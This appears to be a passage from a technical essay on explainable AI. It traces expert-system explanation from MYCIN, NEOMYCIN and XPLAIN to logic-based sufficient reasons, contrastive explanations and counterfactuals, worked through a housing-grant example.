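Clancey and Letsinger rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which states the strategy separately from the medical facts. *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design* (Clancey, 1983) illustrates the change with neurosurgery. To avoid pointless questions, MYCIN's developers put a condition about surgery before a condition about neurosurgery, or wrote a separate rule that a patient who has had no surgery has had no neurosurgery. NEOMYCIN stores the fact that neurosurgery is a type of surgery, and has a general rule that if a class of findings is absent, each member of the class is absent too. This rule also covers heart surgery and any other class added later.

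NEOMYCIN has about 75 of these metarules, or rules about how to use other knowledge. Another one makes the program pursue any more specific form of the current hypothesis that it has not yet considered. Since the metarules don't name particular diseases, the program can use them to explain its approach in general terms. Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, considered such explanations useful for teaching and for drawing analogies between cases. Once the strategy was separated from MYCIN's medical rules, those rules no longer needed backward chaining, which in the diagnostic phase had served only to move from general to specific diseases and to avoid unnecessary questions.

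Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to find out what the parts of their rules were for, and he and Letsinger found the diagnostic strategy the hardest part of the system to formalize. He accepted that the initial effort was unlikely to be worthwhile if nobody wanted explanations and only the original designers maintained the system, but added that even they might find their own rules cryptic after a few months.

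NEOMYCIN also moved part of the problem into its metarules. They have their own order, and the program contains no reason for it. For example, NEOMYCIN considers alternatives to a hypothesis before more specific versions of that hypothesis, but can't explain why.

Adding the missing reasons could make the program worse in other ways. Under one metarule, NEOMYCIN asks a general question before a specific one. In his 1993 notes, Clancey considered replacing this metarule with the conditions that make it sensible, such as the doctor being in a hurry and the specific finding being rare. The program would then need information about how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry. It might also stop asking the general question first in cases where doing so would have helped.

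### Keeping a record of the reasons

*XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) is mainly about support. Its test case was a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. An earlier version of the program generated explanations by translating its code into English. For a patient with too much calcium in the blood, it reported setting "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" to 0.75, but it didn't explain what calcium does to the heart.

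In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout compared running a program without the reasons for its steps to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. The programmer needs those reasons to write the program, but it can run without them. Swartout's solution was to have another program, XPLAIN, write the consulting program and record the reasoning behind it.

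XPLAIN starts with a model of medical facts. According to the model, low potassium, high calcium and the drug digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. XPLAIN also has general principles of treatment, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that adds to a dangerous effect of the drug.

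XPLAIN writes the part of the advisor that guards against poisoning by searching the model for conditions that fit this principle. It finds low potassium and high calcium, writes a check for each, and stores the causal links that made them fit. If a doctor later asks why the advisor needs the potassium level, XPLAIN uses the stored links to explain the danger. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer that points out the similarity to potassium.

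Someone has to write the medical model and the principles before XPLAIN can do any of this. Swartout had expected automatic programming to be too hard, but he found that once he had represented the knowledge well enough for good explanations, getting XPLAIN to write the program was not much more work. However, he had rebuilt only major parts of the advisor, and still had to add the routines that judged whether the treatment was working and adjusted later doses. Some choices also remained unexplained. For example, the advisor multiplies the dose by 0.8 because of high calcium. It can justify a reduction, but XPLAIN gets its numerical constants from the developer, so apparently no reason is recorded for a cut of exactly one fifth. Neches, Swartout and Moore (1985), in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, continued the effort to capture such unstated design knowledge, partly to make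 the systems easier to maintain.

### Names that mean more to the reader than to the program

Even when a program records its reasons, users may not understand the words in them. In 1979, Swartout watched medical students and doctors in training use the old digitalis program. One of them hesitated over a question about whether the patient's "renal function" was stable, because the kidneys were working abnormally but their condition wasn't changing. In the program, "stable" meant "unchanging", but the word could also suggest that all was well. Swartout didn't try to make XPLAIN resolve this kind of confusion.

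Drew McDermott had raised a broader objection to names in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). He criticized AI researchers for giving parts of their programs names that assumed what the researchers still had to show. He called this practice "wishful mnemonics", and Envisioning's glossary entry of that name lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as typical examples. McDermott suggested replacing such a name with a meaningless label like G0034 and checking whether anyone could still tell that the program understood something. Clancey later admitted to a similar mistake. In 1975 he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he thought it would have been more accurate to call them the team's representations of what three doctors knew.

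The housing-grant rules can be put through McDermott's test by replacing "low income" with G1, "needy" with G2 and "excluded" with G3:

- G1 holds if the income is below 20,000.
- G2 holds if G1 holds and the applicant has a dependant.
- G2 holds if the applicant is a pensioner.
- G3 holds if savings exceed 10,000.
- The applicant gets the grant if he or she is a resident and G2 holds, unless G3 holds.

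The program gives the same answers as before, and its traces have the same form. The new version is harder to read and remember, but a reader is less likely to assume that a pensioner with an income of 80,000 will be refused, because "G2" doesn't suggest poverty.

If the five inputs lose their names as well, only the way people use the program connects them to housing. The same formula could control a machine that starts when the power is on, nobody has pressed the emergency stop, and either the guard is closed and an operator is present or the machine is in test mode. Every derivation of a grant would also be a derivation of a start signal.

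A good reply to McDermott's objection is that the way people use a program can fix the meanings of its names quite firmly. "Low income" gets its meaning from a payslip and a limit of 20,000, and an official can check both. Once such records determine the five inputs, the rules settle exactly which applicants count as needy. The official can also test whether "needy" is a good name by asking caseworkers to judge which applicants are in need, without showing them the rules. If they disagree with the program about rich pensioners, "needy" is a misleading name for an exact definition.

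People have to keep checking the definitions, though. MYCIN's developers used "significant" for bacterial cultures that mattered to the diagnosis. According to Clancey, as they added rules, the term came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination. The program still performed correctly, but its rules became harder to understand and change.

### Proofs that nobody can read

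Computer-checked mathematical proofs are the extreme case of a complete trace. They contain every step, and a program checks each one. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016), by Heule, Kullmann and Marek, concerns triples of positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². It proves that the numbers up to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. It is therefore impossible to colour all the positive whole numbers this way.

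The encoding gives each number a yes/no variable for its colour, and each triple two conditions: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue. A SAT solver, a program that searches for values that meet all such conditions, found that no such values exist for the numbers up to 7,825. The search took about two days on a cluster with 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. The proof adds conditions that cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. The last one is a contradiction, so the original problem has no solution. A separate program verified the proof. No person could read it all, and it offers no general idea that explains why the limit is 7,824.

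Many mathematicians want more than this from a proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding, the real goal of mathematics, and that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

But a trace is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the result is correct. The program that checks a proof can be much simpler than the one that found it. A sceptic has to trust the checker and make sure that the conditions express the colouring problem, but doesn't need to understand why the colouring fails. Similarly, if Ben is refused a housing grant after his pay rise and appeals, an official can confirm the refusal by comparing his income with the limit, without knowing why the city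 chose 20,000.

In both cases, the checker can take the rules as given, but medical rules can themselves be wrong. The old digitalis program treated myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid, as a condition that makes patients more sensitive to the drug. For one patient with the disease, the trace correctly shows that the program set the reduction factor to 0.67. But when Swartout tried to have XPLAIN generate this step, myxedema did not fit the principle, because its effect does not add to that of digitalis the way the effects of low potissium and high calcium do. He went back to the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis by the kidneys. The drug therefore builds up in the body, so the disease belonged in a different part of the calculation.

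## Which inputs was a decision based on?

Even if every rule is right, a trace may not show which inputs a decision depended on. It lists the facts the program used, some of which may have made no difference to the decision. It can also omit facts that mattered, such as Ana's pension if the engine stops after the family rule. Researchers who use logic to study explanations therefore use a definition that refers only to inputs and outputs.

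### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that no longer does so if any value is removed. The sufficient reason for Carl's grant is that he is a resident, has no large savings and is a pensioner. Every applicant who shares these three values gets the grant, but no two of them are enough to guarantee it.

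Formally, let f be the function that turns inputs into outputs, v the applicant's inputs and c = f(v) the decision. A set X of inputs is sufficient if

for every possible case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c

A sufficient set of inputs X is a sufficient reason if no smaller set inside X is also sufficient. Marques-Silva (2024) calls such sets abductive explanations in *Logic-Based Explainability*. Other authors call them prime-implicant explanations, after the term in logic for a set of conditions that implies a formula but would no longer imply it if any condition were removed.

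Ana has two sufficient reasons, {R, not S, P} and {R, not S, L, D}. The second is longer, but it also has no unnecessary values, because dropping any of the four would make a refusal possible. Of the 32 possible combinations of inputs, four contain the first set and two contain the second. Ana's own combination contains both, so the two sets cover five combinations in total, and these are the only ones that receive the grant.

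Refusals have sufficient reasons too. The pensioner from outside the city with savings of 15,000 has two, {not R} and {S}, but his trace showed only that the grant rule failed on residence. Seeing both reasons would tell him that moving to the city won't be enough.

The wording of the rules does not affect these sets. Suppose a programmer restricts the family rule to applicants who are not pensioners. The outputs stay the same because pensioners count as needy anyway, but Ben's trace now lists that he is not a pensioner. His only sufficient reason is still {R, not S, L, D}.

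However, a sufficient reason doesn't show which facts the program checked. For example, {R, not S, P} is a correct reason for Ana's grant even if the engine never checked her pension. An auditor who wants to know whether a program checked a particular fact still needs the trace.

### Freeing one input at a time

A simple procedure finds a sufficient reason. It starts with all the applicant's values fixed, then frees one input at a time and checks whether the output can now change. If it can, the procedure fixes that input again. If not, the input stays free. For Ana, it runs as follows:

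| Input to free | Other inputs still fixed | Can the output change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | S, L, D, P | yes, if she is not a resident | keep R |
| S | R, L, D, P | yes, if she has large savings | keep S |
| L | R, S, D, P | no, her pension is enough | drop L |
| D | R, S, P | no, her pension is enough | drop D |
| P | R, S | yes, if she is not a pensioner and has no dependant | keep P |

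The result is {R, not S, P}. If the procedure frees P first, it drops P, because Ana's low income (L) and dependant (D) are enough without it. It then has to keep both L and D, so it ends with {R, not S, L, D}. The reason the user sees therefore depends on the order in which the procedure frees the inputs.

One pass is enough because fixing more values never weakens a guarantee. If freeing R could change the output while L and D were fixed, it can still change the output once they are free, so the procedure never has to return to R. With 20 inputs, it makes 20 checks, although those inputs have more than a million possible subsets. But each check covers every combination of values for the free inputs, and the time this takes depends on the form of the model.

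### Why the path through a tree can mislead

The path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf is always a sufficient reason for the decision, but it can contain conditions that don't matter.

Suppose the city's tree tests residence, savings, income, dependants and pension in that order, and skips questions that can no longer affect the answer. Carl's path contains five conditions: he is a resident, does not have large savings, has a low income, has no dependant and is a pensioner. Only the conditions on residence, savings and pension are needed, but Carl could easily conclude, wrongly, that he would lose the grant if his income rose. The tree in the first section asks about the pension earlier, so Carl's path through it contains just the three necessary conditions. But Ben's path through that tree includes the irrelevant fact that he is not a pensioner.

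Every tree for these rules has at least one path with an unnecessary condition. A pensioner from outside the city with small savings has only one sufficient reason for refusal, {not R}. A resident pensioner with large savings also has only one, {S}. A tree without unnecessary conditions would therefore need one leaf that depends only on residence and another that depends only on savings. A non-resident with large savings would belong at both leaves, which is impossible because each applicant reaches exactly one leaf in a tree.

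*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) proved that the number of unnecessary conditions can grow without limit. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) gives a simpler proof, which can be illustrated with a benefit for anyone who meets at least one of m conditions. Whichever condition the tree tests first, a "yes" settles the case, and a "no" leaves the same problem with m − 1 conditions. Every correct tree must therefore contain a path with m − 1 answers of "no" followed by one "yes". That "yes" is sufficient by itself, so if m is 50, 49 of the 50 conditions on the path are unnecessary, even in the smallest possible tree.

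The 2020 study tested how common this is in practice by training trees on public datasets with two programs. Interpretable AI (IAI) is a recent tool whose makers advertise its trees as interpretable. The experiment limited these trees to six tests per path. ITI is an older program that often grew much deeper trees.

| | IAI | ITI |
|---|---|---|
| Paths with at least one unnecessary condition, on average | 32.1% | 46.9% |
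| Possible input combinations that follow such a path, on average | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| The same share for the worst dataset | 89% | 98% |

The results varied widely between datasets. In IAI's tree for rating cars, 86% of the paths had unnecessary conditions, but its tree for recognizing handwritten digits had none. The last two rows of the table count every possible combination of inputs equally, although some combinations may be rare or never occur. They therefore don't show how many real cases follow a path with unnecessary conditions.

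The 2022 paper also examined trees that other people had published. It lists 24 from textbooks, surveys and research papers, and in each one between 11% and 80% of the paths are redundant. The range is 55% to 75% for trees from two programs designed to produce the best possible small trees. One of these trees classifies tic-tac-toe positions. A path in it tests five squares and applies when there is an X in the top right and bottom right corners, but not in the centre or the other two corners. The two squares with an X are enough to determine the tree's output.

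The gap between a path's length and the number of inputs in its sufficient reasons was largest in deep trees. In an ITI tree for thyroid disease, one path has a length of 40, while its sufficient reasons use five or six inputs. Part of this gap probably arises because ITI's trees can test the same input several times on one path.

Izza and colleagues conclude that people should not call decision trees interpretable if the word means that explanations are short. That is a narrow meaning. Carl can still follow his five-condition path and check that every step is true. The path misleads him only if he assumes that each condition was needed. Removing unnecessary conditions is also fast. In the 2020 experiments, IAI took 70 seconds on average to train a tree, and removing them from all its paths took 0.06 seconds.

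Even with no unnecessary conditions, a path can leave out a reason for the decision. In the tree that tests income before pensions, Ana's path is {R, not S, L, D}. Every condition on it is necessary, but the tree never tests her pension, so the path doesn't contain the reason {R, not S, P}. The 2022 paper deliberately reports only reasons that lie on the path, since these apply to everyone who follows it. Ana's explanation therefore doesn't show that a pay rise wouldn't change her decision.

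### Why lists are harder to explain than trees

A tree makes the check in the deletion procedure easy. For a grant, the program looks at every path that ends in a refusal and makes sure that at least one fixed value blocks it. The tree that asks about income before pensions has four such paths:

| Path to a refusal | Ana's values that block it | Carl's values that block it |
|---|---|---|
| Not a resident | R | R |
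| Resident, large savings | not S | not S |
| Resident, no large savings, low income, no dependant, no pension | D, P | P |
| Resident, no large savings, income not low, no pension | L, P | L, P |

A sufficient reason must contain at least one value from every row. Ana's pension blocks both of the last two paths. Without it, both her dependant and her low income are needed to block them, which gives her a second sufficient reason. Carl has no dependant, so only his pension blocks the third path, and he has only one sufficient reason. For Ana, each row is also a contrastive explanation, a set of inputs whose change could reverse the decision.

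The work grows at most in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree times the number of inputs. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is much harder, even for a tree. It is NP-hard, which means that an algorithm that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that have no known fast solution.

*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2021) showed that finding even one sufficient reason for an ordered rule list's decision is NP-hard. The difficulty is that a rule in a list applies only if all the earlier ones have failed, which is the implicit context that Davis and King warned about. In the housing-grant list, the rule that gives Ben his grant mentions only his low income and his dependant, but these are not sufficient because he also has to be a resident without large savings. Adding the failure of every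 earlier rule makes the reason sufficient, but it then includes the unnecessary fact that he is not a pensioner.

The rule that applied may not mention an input that was sufficient for the decision. One of Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's examples has the same structure as this rule list for a bank: refuse anyone who has both a car loan and a mortgage; else accept anyone without arrears; else refuse. For an applicant with a car loan, a mortgage and arrears, the first rule applies. But the arrears alone were sufficient for refusal, because if the first rule had not applied, the second would not have either, and the last would have refused the applicant.

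The paper's proof starts with the related problem of deciding whether a given list can ever produce a particular output. It takes any set of conditions of the form "A or not B", where at least one part has to be true. For each condition, the list gets a rule that refuses every case violating that condition, here "if A is false and B is true, refuse". The final rule accepts everything else, so the list accepts some case exactly when all the conditions can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of a problem with no known algorithm that is always fast. Checking whether some values guarantee a refusal is similarly difficult, because it requires showing that no case with those values is accepted.

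NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and SAT solvers handle many large problems quickly. In Ignatiev and Marques-Silva's experiments with lists like those used in practice, a solver found explanations very efficiently and could usually find all of them. A computer can therefore explain most such lists, but a person reading a long one has no similarly fast method. Marques-Silva's survey also counts random forests, which combine the votes of many trees, among the hard models. It reports that solvers can explain these efficiently too, but that larger neural networks have remained a challenge.

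### When rules contradict each other

The rules in an unordered set have no implicit context, so they should be easier to read as reasons. But two rules may apply to the same case and give different answers (negative overlap). Suppose one rule gives the grant to resident pensioners and another refuses it to anyone with savings above 10,000. A resident pensioner with savings of 12,000 matches both rules. *No silver bullet* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2023) points out that such a rule set does not define a function from inputs to outputs. Neither rule guarantees the output, which depends on the voting scheme used to resolve the conflict.

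They also criticize an earlier method that looked for overlap only among the cases in a dataset, because rules that agree on all of those cases can still conflict on a new one. A SAT solver can search all possible cases instead. For each pair of rules with different outputs, it checks whether the conditions of both can be true at once. It can also use background constraints to exclude impossible cases, such as a weight that is both above 90 and below 85.

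*On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses this check to work out when a person can read a sufficient reason directly from a rule. If a rule has no negative overlap with any other, its conditions are sufficient for its output. If, in addition, no rule in the set contains a redundant condition, those conditions are a sufficient reason. Strictly, the rules must also cover every case between them, because a default output for the remaining cases can make a condition unnecessary.

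The housing-grant scheme can meet all these requirements with six rules. Two rules give the grant, one when {R, not S, P} holds and the other when {R, not S, L, D} holds. The other four refuse it, when {not R}, {S}, {not L, not P} or {not D, not P} holds. Several rules may apply to one applicant, but they always give the same decision. Ana meets the conditions of both grant rules, so she can read both of her reasons from them. No single path through a tree would show her both.

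Common software rarely produces rule sets this tidy. Siala and colleagues trained models on public datasets with several toolkits and gave the solver an hour for each model. They distinguish between locally and globally redundant conditions. A locally redundant condition follows from the rest of its own rule and the background constraints. For example, if a path tests whether income is below 30,000 and then below 20,000, the first condition is redundant. A globally redundant condition is unnecessary because other rules give the same output when it is false. Carl's low income is globally redundant because pensioners with higher incomes reach another leaf that also gives the grant.

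| Toolkit and model | Models | Out of time | Average number of rules | Models with local redundancy | Models with global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, classification trees | 196 | 21 | 35 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
| scikit-learn, regression trees | 28 | 8 | 70 | 20 (18%) | 0 |
| IAI, classification trees | 177 | 0 | 17 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| IAI, regression trees | 28 | 0 | 56 | 25 (15%) | 2 (0%) |
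| Orange, rule sets | 127 | 12 | 175 | 1 (0%) | 13 (0%) |
| Boomer, rule sets | 180 | 16 | 97 | 6 (0%) | 20 (0%) |

The percentages in brackets are the average share of redundant conditions in the affected models, rounded to whole numbers. Every scikit-learn classification tree that the solver finished analysing contained globally redundant conditions, which on average made up a third of the conditions. Regression trees, which predict a number, had almost none, because two leaves rarely predict exactly the same number. In some rule sets, entire rules were redundant (16 from Orange and 42 from Boomer).

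A tree can't have negative overlap, but the rule sets had a great deal. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different outputs overlapped in Orange's rule set, and 99% did in Boomer's. The overlap in Boomer's is deliberate, because Boomer uses boosting, a method that combines many weak rules into an accurate prediction, so no single rule is meant to decide a case. Orange's figure is more worrying for anyone who reads its rules one by one. But that figure may overstate the problem, because the background constraints in the experiment only kept the values of each input consistent. They excluded a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not impossible combinations of different inputs, so some of the conflicts may concern cases that never occur.

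The same check reveals conflicts between explanations. Anchors is a popular tool that explains single predictions of any model with a rule that is supposed to be sufficient, at least for similar cases. Siala and colleagues repeated its original experiments and looked for pairs of these rules that predict different outputs but can apply to the same case. The table shows the share of such pairs:

| Dataset | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
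|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending after prison | 0.31% | 0.25% | 7.81% | 0.52% |
| Loans that turn out bad | 2.47% | 1.18% | 9.38% | 1.07% |
| Income above $50,000 | 4.03% | 3.27% | 7.86% | 3.61% |

For the neural network that predicts income, even these small shares amount to 3,212 conflicting pairs among 597 rules. The network gives only one answer for any case, so wherever two rules conflict, at least one is wrong.

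### Too many reasons, or too long

A decision can have many sufficient reasons. Izza and colleagues counted 39 sufficient reasons, each with two to four inputs, for some paths in an ITI tree trained on insurance data. In the worst case, the number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Few people would want to read such a long list, but showing only one reason can mislead them, as in Ana's case.

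A shorter answer is to classify each input by the reasons it occurs in. Marques-Silva calls an input necessary if it occurs in every reason, relevant if it occurs in at least one, and irrelevant if it occurs in none.

| Applicant | In every reason | In some reasons | In no reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | R, S | L, D, P | none |
| Ben | R, S, L, D | none | P |
| Carl | R, S, P | none | L, D |

For Ben and Carl, this table tells the whole story. For Ana, like why-provenance, it doesn't show which inputs only work together.

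Even a single reason may be too long to be useful. In one of the 2022 paper's trees, which detects attacks on computer networks, the reasons contain 11 to 13 inputs. One remedy is to accept a set of input values that makes the output very likely instead of certain. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) studies how to compute such sets for decision trees and several other types of model.

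Ben's values {R, not S, L} lead to a grant in three cases out of four if all combinations of inputs are equally likely. A threshold of 75% therefore shortens his reason from four inputs to three, but the shorter reason leaves out his dependant, without whom he would lose the grant. The percentage also depends on who applies. If half of all applicants have a dependant, 10% are pensioners, and the inputs are independent, the same three values lead to a grant only 55% of the time.

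Probabilistic reasons are also harder to find, because fixing more values can weaken the guarantee. If all inputs are equally likely, {R, not S} leads to a grant in 62.5% of cases, but adding that Ben is not a pensioner reduces this to 25%. A single pass of the deletion procedure may therefore stop at a set that still contains unnecessary values. Marques-Silva reports that researchers have since developed methods that are efficient in practice for several types of model.

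A reason can also be too specific. If the program takes Ben's income as a number, his sufficient reason includes the exact value, 19,900. This is correct, but Ben can't tell from it that 19,999 would have led to the same output. Marques-Silva describes "inflated" explanations, which replace each value with a range or set of values that still guarantees the output, such as an income below 20,000.

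### Impossible cases

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of inputs, including those that can't occur, which can make reasons longer than necessary. Suppose the city pays the pensions itself, and only to residents. Carl's pension then implies that he is a resident, so {not S, P} is sufficient for every applicant who could exist. Under the ordinary definition, the reason must still include his residence, to rule out non-resident pensioners.

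Background constraints solve this by limiting the check to possible cases. According to Izza and colleagues, simple if-then constraints, such as "if a pensioner, then a resident", don't make it fundamentally harder to find a reason in a tree. Someone has to supply the constraints, but Siala and colleagues note that users may not know all of them. Marques-Silva mentions a method that infers them instead.

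A missing constraint only makes a reason longer than necessary, but a false constraint can make it wrong. If the city began paying pensions to people who had moved away, {not S, P} would no longer be sufficient, because a former resident with a pension and small savings would match Carl's reason but would still be ineligible under the grant rule.

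## What would have to be different for the output to change?

Ana's sufficient reasons show which facts guarantee her grant. She may also want to know what could end it, and an applicant without a grant will want to know what would get them one. Both need to know which changes to the inputs would change the decision.

### Contrastive explanations

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of inputs whose change can alter the output while all the other inputs stay fixed. As before, let f be the function that turns inputs into outputs and v the applicant's inputs. A set Y of inputs can change the decision if

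there is a case x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

Y is a contrastive explanation if no smaller set inside Y can also change the decision.

Ana would lose the grant if she moved away or if her savings rose above 10,000, so {R} and {S} are contrastive explanations. No other single change would end the grant, because she counts as needy under two rules. Changing both L and D would not end it, but changing P together with either L or D would. The complete list of contrastive explanations is {R}, {S}, {P, L} and {P, D}. Changing L, D and P together would also end the grant, but that set is left out because it contains {P, L} and {P, D}, each of which is enough.

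The definition needs adjusting for other kinds of output. If the city paid three levels of grant, an applicant could look for the changes that lead to one particular level. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva mention this variation for rule lists. For numerical outputs, Marques-Silva counts a difference as a change only if it exceeds a threshold. Without a threshold, a one-cent difference in a payment would count.

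A program can quickly find all the contrastive explanations for a decision tree's output. For each path to a different outcome, it collects the set of values that block the path, as in the table of refusal paths for Ana and Carl. It then deletes every set that contains another. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the size of the tree and the number of inputs. Each leaf yields at most one contrastive explanation, so there can't be more of them than leaves, but there can be more sufficient reasons than leaves. For a rule list, even one contrastive explanation can be hard to find, as can a sufficient reason.

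### How reasons and changes determine each other

The sufficient reasons for a decision determine its contrastive explanations, and vice versa. The sets in the table below list inputs by name only, without their values.

| Applicant | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | {R, S, P}, {R, S, L, D} | {R}, {S}, {P, L}, {P, D} |
| Ben | {R, S, L, D} | {R}, {S}, {L}, {D} |
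| Carl | {R, S, P} | {R}, {S}, {P} |
| Ben after his pay rise (no grant) | {L, P} | {L}, {P} |
| Pensioner outside the city with savings of 15,000 (no grant) | {R}, {S} | {R, S} |

Each of Ana's contrastive explanations shares at least one input with each of her sufficient reasons. R and S are each a contrastive explanation on their own because both reasons contain them. The others combine P from the first reason with either L or D from the second. Likewise, her two sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that share an input with every contrastive explanation, as the table of refusal paths showed. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets.

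Suppose that fixing the inputs in X guarantees the output, that changing the inputs in Y can change it, and that X and Y have no input in common. Then we could change the output by changing Y while X stayed fixed, which contradicts the assumption that X guarantees the output. So every sufficient set shares at least one input with every contrastive explanation.

If X does not guarantee the output, some case agrees with the applicant on all of X but has a different output. The inputs on which that case differs from the applicant contain a contrastive explanation, which shares no inputs with X. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when it shares an input with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal such sets are the sufficient reasons. The reverse holds because changing the inputs in a set Y can change the output exactly when the inputs outside Y are not sufficient, which means that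 Y shares an input with every sufficient reason.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) traces this result to Raymond Reiter, who had proved a similar one for diagnosing faulty devices. It follows that an input occurs in some sufficient reason exactly when it occurs in some contrastive explanation. Carl's income and lack of a dependant occur in neither. *On Logic-Based Explainability with Partially Specified Inputs* (2023) extends the duality to cases with missing values. If Ana left her income blank, the program could still give her the grant because of her pension. But her only sufficient reason would be {R, S, P}, and P alone would become a contrastive explanation.

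The duality also provides a way to list both kinds of explanation. According to Marques-Silva, programs for most types of model do this with an algorithm called MARCO. It repeatedly picks a set of inputs that meets every contrastive explanation found so far and contains no sufficient reason found so far. If the set guarantees the output, the program shrinks it to a sufficient reason. If not, a case with a different output provides a new contrastive explanation. For Ana, it could run like this:

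| Set picked | Does it guarantee the grant? | What the program learns |
|---|---|---|
| none | no, she could live elsewhere | {R} can change the decision |
| {R} | no, she could have large savings | {S} can change it |
| {R, S} | no, she could have a higher income and no pension | {P, L} can change it |
| {R, S, L} | no, she could have no dependant and no pension | {P, D} can change it |
| {R, S, P} | yes | first sufficient reason |
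| {R, S, L, D} | yes | second sufficient reason |

No further set qualifies, so both lists are complete.

The list of sufficient reasons for a decision can be much longer or much shorter than the list of contrastive explanations. Suppose a benefit has ten conditions and applicants can satisfy each in two ways. Someone who satisfies all ten in both ways has 1,024 sufficient reasons, like the sets in de Kleer's labels, but only ten contrastive explanations, one for each condition. Someone who satisfies none of the conditions has ten sufficient reasons for the refusal and 1,024 minimal ways to reverse it. Any decision tree for this benefit must therefore have at least 1,024 leaves that grant it.

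### Naming the new values

After his pay rise, Ben has an income of 20,900 and gets no grant. If the program takes income as a number, his contrastive explanation {L} shows that a different income could change the decision, but not which income. A counterfactual gives a specific value, such as "with an income of 19,999, Ben would have received the grant." People usually want the nearest counterfactual, the one that differs least from the actual case. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recommended such statements in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can provide them without disclosing its model.

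To find the nearest counterfactual in a tree, a program looks at every leaf with the desired outcome. The tests on the path to a leaf allow a range of values for each input. For each leaf, the program moves any of the applicant's values that are outside their range to the closest permitted value and calculates the total distance. It then picks the leaf with the smallest total.

The result depends on how one measures distance. Suppose that people become pensioners at 67 and that Eva is a 45-year-old resident with small savings, an income of 20,300 and no dependant. The tree in the first section has two leaves that give a grant. Eva can reach one by becoming a pensioner, and the other by earning 301 less and having a dependant. In the second and third rows of the table, a change in a yes/no input and a change of 10,000 in income each count as 1.

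| Measure | Becoming a pensioner | Lower income and a dependant |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs that change | 1 | 2 |
| Sum of the changes | 1 | 1.03 |
| Largest single change | 1 | 1 |
| Time needed | 22 years | one month, if her father is about to move in and depend on her |

The first three measures are standard in machine learning, and none of them favours the option that Eva could take. If an official told her that the output would change if she were a pensioner, that would be true, but she couldn't act on it. The program can avoid such answers if someone marks the inputs that applicants can't change, or rates how hard each change would be. It then ignores any leaf that the applicant can't reach. But people differ in what they can change. A pension might be realistic for someone aged 66, and few people can acquire a dependant at will.

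Knowing that an input affected a decision can help an applicant challenge it, even if she cannot change that input. If Eva were a pensioner and the city had recorded her status wrongly, learning that a pension would have secured the grant would show her which record to correct. She would not learn this from a program that left out all unchangeable inputs.

Counterfactuals also assume that the other inputs stay the same. Ana's list suggests that she could lose her pension and keep her grant. But if she also took a job that paid 25,000, P and L would both change, and so would the decision. Ben would have to give up 901 in income to get the grant, and the rules don't show whether the grant is worth that much. The city could also lower the income limit before he applied again.

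### Ranking inputs that only matter together

Ana's pension and her low income both matter, even though changing either one alone would not end the grant. Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). In their measure, an input's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that input.

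Their example is an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before one more switch could change the result, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a responsibility of 1.

Ana's residence and savings each have a responsibility of 1. Her pension has a responsibility of 1/2, because the decision would depend on it after one other change, such as a higher income. Her income and her dependant also have 1/2 each.

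Carl's case shows why the definition needs care. His income is low, but it plays no part in his grant because he has no dependant. Yet if he had a dependant and no pension, the decision would depend on his income, which suggests a responsibility of 1/3. Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition of a cause excludes such cases by also requiring the output to stay the same when only some of the other changes occur. Carl's income fails this test because he would lose the grant if only his pension changed. With this requirement, the responsibility of a yes/no input is 1 divided by the size of the smallest contrastive explanation that contains it, or 0 if none does.

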